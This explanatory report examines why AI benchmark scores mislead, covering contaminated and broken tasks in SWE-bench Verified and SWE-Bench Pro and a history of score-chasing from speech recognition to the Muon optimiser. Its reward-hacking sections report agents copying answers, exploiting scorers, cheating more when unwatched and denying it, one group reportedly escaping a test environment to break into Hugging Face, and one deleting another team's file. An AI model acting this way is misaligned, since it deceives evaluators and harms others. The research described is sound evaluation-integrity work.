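The Soofi S developers made an honest mistake, and others discovered it because the data was public. A company that keeps its data secret could make the same mistake without outsiders noticing. By then GPQA Diamond was also losing importance. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of how it tests models, lists the benchmark among "legacy" evaluations.

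### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, had both contaminated tasks and faulty tests. Released in 2023, it gives a model a description of a real bug and the code from before the repair. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 that seemed fair, which became SWE-bench Verified.

By early 2026 the best score had climbed to 80.9%, from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

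- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a detail that a correct fix didn't need. One test required a function named get_annotation, although the task description never mentioned the name.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for something the task hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but its tests checked the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

These percentages apply only to the difficult tasks OpenAI chose to audit. They amount to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. If those tasks were impossible to pass without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%, three points above the record.

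Contamination helps a model more when the tests are flawed. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model will usually fail unless it remembers the name from the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a setting that the task description didn't require but the software's later release notes described. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record had risen in six months.

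OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers and could have revealed them, so a second program checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI didn't say how many tasks each model remembered or how much this raised its score. The audit is good evidence that all three models were trained on parts of the test, but it can't show which of them gained most.

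*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites two similar findings from other research. One is that 32.67% of successful fixes in a study were for tasks whose bug report or comments gave away the solution. The other is that models could name the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, compared with at most 53% elsewhere.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. The ranking at the top was already uncertain because chance alone could explain the score differences among the 13 leading entries. Differences in what each model had memorized made it even harder to tell which was best.

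### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks, and OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it. No model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. But the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI decided to audit this benchmark too.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these under a researcher's supervision and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers looked at each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

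The two reviews agreed more on whether a task was broken than on why. As before, many tests were too strict or checked for things the task hadn't mentioned. Some task descriptions pointed models toward the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too lenient, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves every sound task scores 70%, so at least 10 points of the best score, 80.3%, must have come from broken tasks. With the two reviews' own figures, the minimum is about 8 or 14 points. The model might have earned these points through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory of the original code, or by fully solving some tasks despite an unclear description. But the rise from 23.3% is far too large for broken tasks alone to explain, even if the model passed all of them.

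### Whether models learned to code

Developers can reasonably reply that training on coding tasks made their models better at coding. The rise in SWE-Bench Pro scores is consistent with this, but it could also come from familiarity with popular software. Testing models on new tasks or altered versions of old ones isn't enough to show which explanation is right, because models may score lower just because those tasks are harder.

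A better comparison alters old and new tasks in the same way. If scores then fall only on the old tasks, the models had probably been relying on memory. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They disguised the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering code and rewriting parts of it. The disguised programs behaved as before and contained the same bugs.

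| Model | Solved in original form | Solved in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

The Gemini model's figures come from the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, and the others from all 500. Every model did worse but kept 75% to 92% of its original score. The two GPT models swapped places, though the gap between them was small enough both times to be due to chance.

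New names caused most of the drop in scores. In the three models tested with only the names changed, scores fell by 6 to 7 points. Rewording the bug report had little effect. Most of the models' extra work was navigating the code. In one example, an agent needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same fix.

Chen and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 new tasks, drawn from bugs reported after the model's release. It solved 19 of them (17.3%) with or without the disguise. This suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks much harder, so the loss on SWE-bench Verified probably came from lost familiarity. But if the disguise had reduced the score by the same proportion as on the old tasks, the model would have solved only four or five fewer, a difference that a sample this small could easily miss. The researchers also tested only one model on the new tasks.

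Familiarity can also be useful. A programmer who works on Django, a popular web framework used in many of the benchmark's tasks, benefits from a model that already knows where things are in Django's code. The disguise removes this knowledge along with any memory of the test. The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore a better guide to how these models would handle a company's private code than to how much of their score was undeserved. The models kept most of their score, so the developers' reply is largely right about ability, but the original score still overstates how well the models handle unfamiliar software.

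Larger gaps between models also seem to survive changes to the tasks. Qin and colleagues repeated MaxxBench, an experiment that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 coding tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%, so Kimi stayed ahead by a smaller margin. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026) compared 16 models on data-science tasks from before and after June 2024 and found a correlation of 0.95 between the models' rankings on the two sets. Some of the models are recent enough that their training data could include both sets. Among four leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.4 came first on the 904 older tasks but tied for last on the 96 newer ones, three tasks behind the leaders.

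## Scores earned without doing the task

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. During a test, it works in a computer environment prepared for the task, and a program or a second model then decides whether it succeeded. Researchers call it reward hacking when the agent passes without solving the problem, which can happen if the environment contains the answer or the scorer accepts something other than a solution. An agent can do this even if it has never seen the test before.

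### How an agent can pass without a solution

Many benchmarks reuse problems that people have already solved in public, so an agent may often be able to find the solution online or in the files it can open. The makers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model copied about a quarter of its correct fixes from the software's version history. Without credit for those fixes, its score would be about 61%.

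Other tests are too weak. If a task requires a program that can sort any list but the test uses only three lists, code that merely stores those three lists in sorted form will pass.

Some scorers respond to the form of an answer. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a "null model", which ignores the question, scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by exploiting the way an AI judge reads answers. Other scorers rely on a report that the agent can change, which lets the agent alter its own score.

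### Deliberate gaming and unprompted shortcuts

A developer can exploit these weaknesses on purpose, but models also find them without being told to cheat. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes an extreme case from July 2026. A group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

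One likely cause is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results and can therefore reward a shortcut as much as a solution. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models on tasks that offered shortcuts and found cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement training, cheated much less.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents knew only that the team would accept anything that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

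A developer that never checks the transcripts can benefit from cheating it didn't ask for. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of the four companies in their study that test their models' security skills, and found none that described checking those results for cheating.

### The BenchJack audit

To find out how easily benchmarks can be gamed, Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI agent that tries to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks. It first maps how a benchmark runs and where the scorer depends on something the agent can influence. It then checks for eight common kinds of flaw, writes an exploit and runs it. An exploit counts only if it goes through the benchmark's official procedure and uses information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

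BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. It found 219 flaws in all. Most affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and those that affected every task caused nearly all the damage.

Like the majority-vote attack on leaderboards, this is a worst case and doesn't show how much of any published score came from cheating. But the IQuest case shows the problem is real, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite an audit that attributed 18% to 25% of Claude Opus passes on SWE-Bench Pro to answers in the software's history.

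Wang, Li and colleagues also had a second AI agent repair the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but when BenchJack looked for new ones, the number of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Some of the others let the agent and the scorer share an environment, which a small repair can't change. On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%. By the end, BenchJack found no exploitable tasks on two of them, though another attacker might.

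### Errors in the tasks

Honest mistakes like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench are common in other benchmarks. For *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent read the instructions, environment and tests of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported a major error when a flaw, such as contradictory instructions, appeared to make a task unsolvable.

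The agent found major errors in 25.7% of the tasks. The share was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). The researchers checked 56 of these findings by hand, fully confirming 73% and partly confirming another 18%. If the same share of all the findings would be fully confirmed, the agent correctly flagged major errors in about a fifth of the tasks. It also missed 7 of 21 problems that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had fixed independently.

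*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) similarly concludes that flaws in benchmarks cause many apparent agent failures. Its automated audit of a scientific benchmark found 12 errors that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Checking 50 complex biology tasks cost less than $15.

Unlike exploits, which raise scores, errors of this kind tend to lower them. When Wang, Bianchi and colleagues removed the flagged tasks, average performance rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and the ranking of models changed. An auditor that reads failed attempts might mistake an agent's failure for an error in the task, and removing that task would also raise the average. The researchers tested for this and report that it didn't explain the additional errors found by reading those attempts.

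Koyejo lists both exploits and honest errors among the threats to a ranking, and together they can change which model ranks first. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are impossible to solve honestly. Model A solves 60 of the other 80 and scores 60%. Model B solves 56 of them but also passes 8 of the impossible tasks by cheating, so it scores 64% and ranks first. Without the broken tasks, A leads 75% to 70%.

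### How often models cheat

Kouremetis and colleagues tested whether models cheat when they have the opportunity. They gave 22 models web access and 23 tasks from Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the solver breaks into a program or cracks a cipher to obtain a hidden string called a flag. They counted it as cheating if a model searched for a published solution or the flag, or looked in its own environment for the flag or the scoring files. Reading about a general technique didn't count.

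An AI judge read the transcript of every run. It tended to overlook things in long transcripts, so a simple program also searched them for suspicious commands. The judge then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled the rest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that AI judges were highly effective at spotting clear cases of cheating on programming tasks, and that hidden tests added little.

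When the models received no instructions about cheating, 78 of their 210 passes (37.1%) involved it. Only an older DeepSeek model never cheated, and it passed no tasks. Earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of all runs and 3.4% of successful ones. The 37.1% figure is higher partly because it includes searches that may not have found anything useful.

The researchers then repeated the test with two sets of instructions. One model's run failed under the milder instructions, so the second row covers only 21 models.

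| Instructions about cheating | Passes | With cheating | Without cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 | 132 |
| Solve the task legitimately | 204 | 30 | 174 |
| Detailed list of banned actions, with automatic failure | 185 | 11 | 174 |

The original instructions didn't forbid web searches, so some people would call many of these cases resourceful rather than dishonest. The cheating also inflated the scores less than the number of passes with cheating suggests. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the original instructions, 11 of them with cheating, so Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as 2.4 times too high. But when told to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20 without cheating, so its original score roughly matched what it could do.

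Across all the models, the original pass rate was 15 percentage points above the rate of passes without cheating. When the models were told not to cheat, their rate of passes without cheating rose to about 6 or 7 points below the original pass rate. This smaller gap is probably a better estimate of how much cheating exaggerated their ability, although each model attempted each task only once under each set of instructions.

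Even under the strictest instructions, eight models earned at least one pass by cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on security tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Cheating rates vary greatly by task. Kouremetis and colleagues cite tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which leading models cheated in 0.7% of runs on general tasks but in over 30% on research engineering.

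### Code that passes the tests but not a review

An agent can also pass a benchmark without cheating and still produce work that nobody would use. In a March 2026 study, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

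Maintainers' judgments vary, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%. A model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower than their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Some changes didn't fix the bug properly or broke other code, and better tests might have caught these problems. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models did, a difference that the benchmark's tests don't measure.

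METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The adjusted scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, but that difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The study is much better evidence that SWE-bench Verified overstated how many usable fixes these models produced than that their progress was illusory.

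### Cheating by the newest models

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how models behave in safety tests. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with results for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test, reported by InternetUA and by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

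| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheated, and both Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But these rates can't be compared with the 37.1% on Cybench, because the tasks differ and Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader. Faisal's example is an agent that was supposed to free up storage space and deleted a large file another team was using, which is harmful but wouldn't necessarily raise a benchmark score.

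A low cheating rate may also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tried one scenario designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the author added a line saying the scenario was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a real coding task from Terminal-Bench after the author raised the score the model needed to reach. The author calls these results very tentative.

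*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found awareness of being tested had influenced a choice by its Mythos 5.2 model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The newest models probably do cheat less, but tests built to catch cheating may therefore exaggerate the improvement.

### What exploits have taught researchers

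BenchJack's repairs worked best where the benchmark already separated the agent from the scorer, so designers need to build in that separation from the start. Its makers turned the flaws they found into a 30-question checklist for benchmark designers.

Research on cheating has also helped explain how training and shared work affect a model's conduct, which is useful well beyond benchmarks. Vaid found that 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. These results came from people who studied cheating deliberately, rather than from developers trying to raise a score.

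There is much less evidence that exploits have led to better ways of doing the tasks. A network design that wins on ImageNet can be trained on other images, but copying a stored answer doesn't help other teams repair new software. Finding a flaw in a scorer does take skill, and BenchJack shows that an AI agent can use that skill to improve tests. But it is a computer security skill, so a coding benchmark that awards points for it is measuring the wrong skill.

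## Cases where score-chasing came before an advance

Several famous advances followed years of work aimed at a score, and defenders of benchmarks often cite them. Exploiting a faulty scorer, by contrast, has left little that other teams could use. What we can conclude from such an advance depends on what people did to raise the score, who dismissed it as a trick, what lasted, and whether the advance depended on the contest or only came after it.

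### Speech recognition

The speech recognisers that did well in DARPA's 1987 test contained few rules of phonetics or grammar. In the standard statistical method, a program picks the sequence of words W that maximises

P(S | W) × P(W),

where S is the recorded sound. The first factor is the chance that those words would produce that sound, and the second is how common the sequence of words is. "Two" and "too" sound the same, so the first factor can't separate them. But if "two" follows "I have" a hundred times as often as "too" does in the program's training text, the program writes "two". It needs no account of what either word means, so it is easy to see why people called such methods "dumb".

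Quanta Magazine says the poor performance of more sophisticated AI in that test helped cause a 25-year funding slump. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2021) puts the start of the slump earlier, before Charles Wayne began his DARPA speech programme. The book quotes Kenneth Church, who called Wayne's programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

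The contest gave rival groups a reason to switch to the statistical methods that became the basis of the field. It didn't produce those methods, since Jelinek's group at IBM had been working on speech since 1972. The rival groups might have switched without the contest, though probably later, by an unknown number of years.

The gains also had limits that an average score would not show. TIMIT, a dataset from Wayne's programme, contains recordings of 630 people reading ten sentences each. Most of the speakers were Texas Instruments employees, about 92% were white, and 70% were men. Barocas and colleagues report that early recognisers performed unequally across racial and other groups, and that commercial systems still have racial gaps in performance.

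### ImageNet and the dog breeds

The ImageNet competition ran every year from 2010 to 2017, and some of the skills it rewarded had little practical use. Of its 1,000 classes, 118 were dog breeds and only three were kinds of people: groom, baseball player and scuba diver. Hardt recalls in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that telling a Blenheim spaniel from a Welsh springer became "a matter of serious rivalry". A model that improved by ten points only on dogs would gain about 1.2 points overall, enough to overtake a close competitor.

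ImageNet included many dog breeds partly because researchers at the time wanted to make progress on problems with many classes, some of them very similar, as Barocas and colleagues explain. Skill on ImageNet was also less narrow than it looked, since the leading model designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot, a dataset that shares none of ImageNet's classes.

AlexNet's victory in 2012 is the best-known advance linked to a benchmark, but it drew little on the small gains of the previous two years. Those gains came mostly from other kinds of program, which AlexNet replaced with a design much like one from 1989. AlexNet did need ImageNet's huge collection of labelled photographs, which about 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries had helped to produce. The contest also provided a public comparison that sceptics found hard to dismiss. An equally large dataset without a leaderboard might have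 been enough to train the network, but perhaps would not have persuaded so many people so quickly.

After 2012, score-chasing and new designs were more closely linked, because developers often tried their ideas on CIFAR-10 first. More than 15,000 papers reported results on it. Hardt says some of the best ImageNet designs began on CIFAR-10, but he calls this "folklore", and checking it properly would require records of what each team tried first. The similar rankings on the two benchmarks make the claim believable.

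Developers also reused the trained networks themselves. A network trained on ImageNet can be the starting point for a different task, such as recognising other species, and then needs fewer new examples. According to Barocas and colleagues, ImageNet often enters practical applications this way. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from language processing and not from the ImageNet contest.

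### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings at least 10% more accurately than its own program. By 2009, 5,169 teams had made 44,014 submissions. The data contained 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 subscribers, about 1.2% of the possible subscriber-film pairs, and competitors had to predict missing ratings. Netflix measured their root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical error in stars, with large errors counting for more.

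Matrix factorisation, the method that became famous, gives every subscriber and every film a short list of numbers. Suppose a subscriber's numbers are 0.8 and −0.5 and a film's are 1.0 and 0.4. Multiplying them in pairs and adding the results gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so if the average rating is 3.6 stars, the program predicts 4.2. The program adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the known ratings. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, but they often come to represent something recognisable, such as a taste for comedy.

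Barocas and colleagues point out that researchers had proposed this method for search by 1990 and for film recommendations by 1998, although people often credit it to the contest, and in particular to a contestant who used the name Simon Funk. But before the contest it wasn't clear that the method did better than looking for similar customers or similar films, and the leaderboard settled that question on data that everyone trusted.

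The winning entry, by contrast, blended the predictions of hundreds of models, which works because their errors partly cancel. Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million* (2012) quotes Netflix's account of what it used instead. Netflix put two methods into production, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Techdirt reports that their errors were 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 when blended. If Netflix had simply averaged the two predictions, a gain this small would imply a correlation of about 0.93 between their errors. Most of the error was common to both, so adding more models of the same sort would bring smaller and smaller gains.

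Approximate figures in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender* follow the same pattern:

| Method | Error in stars |
|---|---|
| Comparing similar customers | 0.93 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.90 |
| Extended matrix factorisation | 0.88 |
| Blend of many methods | under 0.87 |

Moving from comparing similar customers to the extended form of matrix factorisation cut the error by about 0.05 stars, while blending it with all the other methods cut little more than another 0.01. Progress slowed accordingly. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* reports that the leaders improved on Netflix's program by more than 8.5% within 18 months. The remaining 1.5 points took over a year.

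Netflix tested some of the later methods but said that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" (quoted in FlowingData's *Why 1m Netflix algorithm never went to production*, 2012). Even the two methods it adopted needed work, because they were built for 100 million ratings and Netflix had more than 5 billion, with new ones constantly arriving. The company's business had also moved toward streaming, according to Murray's university lecture notes (2016), so the predictions that the prize rewarded mattered less.

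Lathia (2016) was surprised by how little of the thousands of hours of work reached Netflix's customers, but credits the contest with showing that the date of a rating matters and with helping to popularize restricted Boltzmann machines. The useful methods didn't depend on the final blend and were available well before the end, so a contest that stopped after 18 months would probably have produced most of the same benefit.

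Two researchers identified some of the supposedly anonymous subscribers in Netflix's contest data by matching their ratings with public ones on the film site IMDb. Lawsuits followed, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest.

### A training race and the Muon optimiser

The clearest recent case began with modded-nanogpt, a contest organised by the programmer Keller Jordan to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. The model has 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and entrants may tune almost anything to suit that one model and dataset. The blogger varunneal reports that the record fell from 45 minutes to about 2.2 minutes.

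The NanoGPT speedrun produced Muon, which several companies have since used to train very large models. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT speedrun WR dropped by 20 in 3 months*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared the speedrun to finding better ways to grow harmless bacteria at home and thought it "quite unlikely to lead to any substantial advancement".

#### How Muon works

Muon is an optimiser, the rule that decides how to change a network's weights after each batch of training data. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's change separately, using the recent gradients for that weight (estimates of how changing it would affect the error). Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and works on the whole matrix at once:

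1. Average the recent gradients into a matrix M. Mathematically, M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions of change and Σ contains the strength of each direction.
2. Divide M by its overall size, so that no strength is greater than 1.
3. Replace every strength s with 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵, and do this five times.
4. Change the weights by the resulting matrix, scaled by a chosen step size.

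The third step makes the strengths nearly equal. If one direction starts at 0.9 and another at 0.1, they end at about 0.68 and 0.71. The network therefore also learns from directions that the strongest few would otherwise outweigh. In practice, the program never calculates U, Σ or V. It uses a few matrix multiplications that have the same effect, which graphics processors do quickly.

According to PyTorch, the organisation behind a widely used machine-learning library, Muon trained the contest's model 35% faster than AdamW, so a run took about 26% less time. Muon also cut training time by about 25% on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

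#### From the race to large models

*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that the advantage of the version that won the race shrank as models and training runs grew. Some weights had become too large for the number format used in training to represent precisely, so the team added weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

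Liu and colleagues also corrected the size of the changes. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change under Muon is 1/√max(A, B), so a matrix whose longer side is 4,096 gets changes half as large as one whose longer side is 1,024. They multiplied each change by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the typical change 0.2 for every shape, about the same as under AdamW. They reported that, with both repairs, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's computation to reach the same result.

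Moonshot then trained its large model Kimi K2 with a variant of Muon called MuonClip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the run covered 15.5 trillion tokens (word fragments) without any of the sudden jumps in error that often disturb training. It also lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among other models trained with Muon. The largest of these runs are thousands of times bigger than the contest's runs.

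#### What later tests found

Outside researchers confirmed that Muon is better than AdamW in many settings, but mostly by less than Moonshot had reported. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers with equal care. They found that tuning a single setting in a popular AdamW recipe could double its speed on a model with 100 million parameters. Many papers that claimed a twofold gain had therefore compared their method with a badly tuned baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) obtained a similar result for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters.

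| Test | Model size | Saving over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Training race | 124 million | 26% less time |
| Follow-up to the race | 1.5 billion | 25% less time |
| Liu and colleagues | several sizes | 48% less computation |
| Wen and colleagues | about 0.1 billion | 23–29% fewer tokens |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 9% fewer tokens |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers II* | 1.2 billion | 9% fewer tokens |

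The race's figure for its small model therefore agrees well with the careful independent test at that size, although the race measures time and the test measures tokens. Jordan had argued that a popular race protects against badly tuned rivals, because anyone who can make AdamW work as well as Muon can switch back and take the record. varunneal quotes him as saying, "I only trust speedruns." The comparison supports him for small models, but Wen and colleagues found that the saving shrank at larger sizes.

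A 9% saving in tokens may not save any time, because optimisers like Muon do extra work at each step. Wen and colleagues note that good software can keep this overhead below 10%, but an overhead close to 10% would cancel the saving. Less efficient software can add more. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues trained very small models on one graphics processor with a basic version of Muon. On equal data, Muon achieved a lower test error than AdamW in all 20 paired runs. But the optimiser took up 56–70% of the training time with Muon, compared with 6–9% with AdamW, and on equal time AdamW did better on both language models.

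At large scale, Muon's main benefit may be that it works with very large batches, which the race never measured. A developer who processes more text in each step can spread the work over more processors, but AdamW performs poorly with very large batches. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a study by the chipmaker NVIDIA, found that Muon remained stable at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW's results got worse. At the ordinary batch size, a 30-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% on coding with either optimiser, and on mathematics it scored 82.5% with Muon and 79.7% with AdamW. A 72-billion-parameter model trained with Muon and double the batch size scored 4.5 points higher on coding than one trained with AdamW, but 3.3 points lower on mathematics.

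*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) estimates that Muon saves 10–15% of tokens and likewise finds that the saving holds or grows with larger batches. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that whether Muon or AdamW does better after fine-tuning depends on the amount of pretraining data. Muon is a real advance, but how much it saves depends on the model, the software and the hardware.

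#### How much the race contributed

Muon depended on its contest more than matrix factorisation or AlexNet did on theirs, because people developed it there to set records. Some of its mathematics was older. Khona and colleagues show that, without its averaging over time, Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018, gives the same weight update as Muon. Competing for records encouraged people to find an efficient way to do the calculation, and every later record attempt tested the result again.

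Most of the race's progress has not led to a similar advance. The time fell from 45 minutes to 2.2, a twentyfold gain. The switch to Muon accounts for a factor of only 1.35, so other changes, including refinements to Muon, must account for a further factor of about 15. Some of these probably help only a small model on one kind of machine.

Jordan has since opened a track in which entrants may change only the optimiser and its settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company that has entered AI agents in the track, says a result must beat a threshold for random noise, so nobody can win by repeating a run until chance produces a good result. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* reports that AdamW needed 5,625 steps on this track and Muon 3,325. Changes made under these rules are easier to try elsewhere, because the entrant can't also adapt the model to suit them.

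### A compiler trick outside AI

Computer makers also chased benchmark scores around 1990. SPEC, an industry consortium, compared computers by timing ten programs, one of which, matrix300, only multiplied matrices. *The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks*, a textbook supplement, says matrix300 spent 99% of its time on a single line of code. Several companies bought or developed compilers (software that turns source code into machine instructions) to speed up that line.

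They used a technique called blocking. Multiplying two 300-by-300 matrices uses every number 300 times. A simple program works through whole rows and columns, and by the time it uses a number again, other data has pushed that number out of the processor's small, fast memory. Blocking divides the matrices into squares that fit into fast memory and does as much work as possible on each before moving on. For matrices of size N and squares of size B, this cuts the number of accesses to slow memory from about 2N³ to about 2N³/B + N². If N is 300 and B is 30, the number falls from 54 million to about 1.9 million.

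Matrix300 became more than nine times faster on one IBM machine, while the speeds of eight of the other nine programs hardly changed. SPEC's overall score was a geometric mean of all ten results, so a ninefold gain on one program raised the score by about 25%. The machine now ran matrix300 730 times faster than SPEC's reference computer did, compared with 30 to 140 times faster for most of the others. SPEC dropped matrix300 in 1992.

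John Mashey, one of SPEC's founders, did not regard this as cheating. In *gcc as benchmark?*, a series of online posts, Mashey (1995) described blocking as a fundamental improvement in compilers that "just happened to blow away the benchmark". The score became useless, but blocking remained useful because it speeds up many calculations with large matrices. Programmers already knew how to do it by hand, so the technique didn't depend on SPEC, but Mashey suspected that the competition had encouraged companies to build better compilers.

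### Scores that led nowhere

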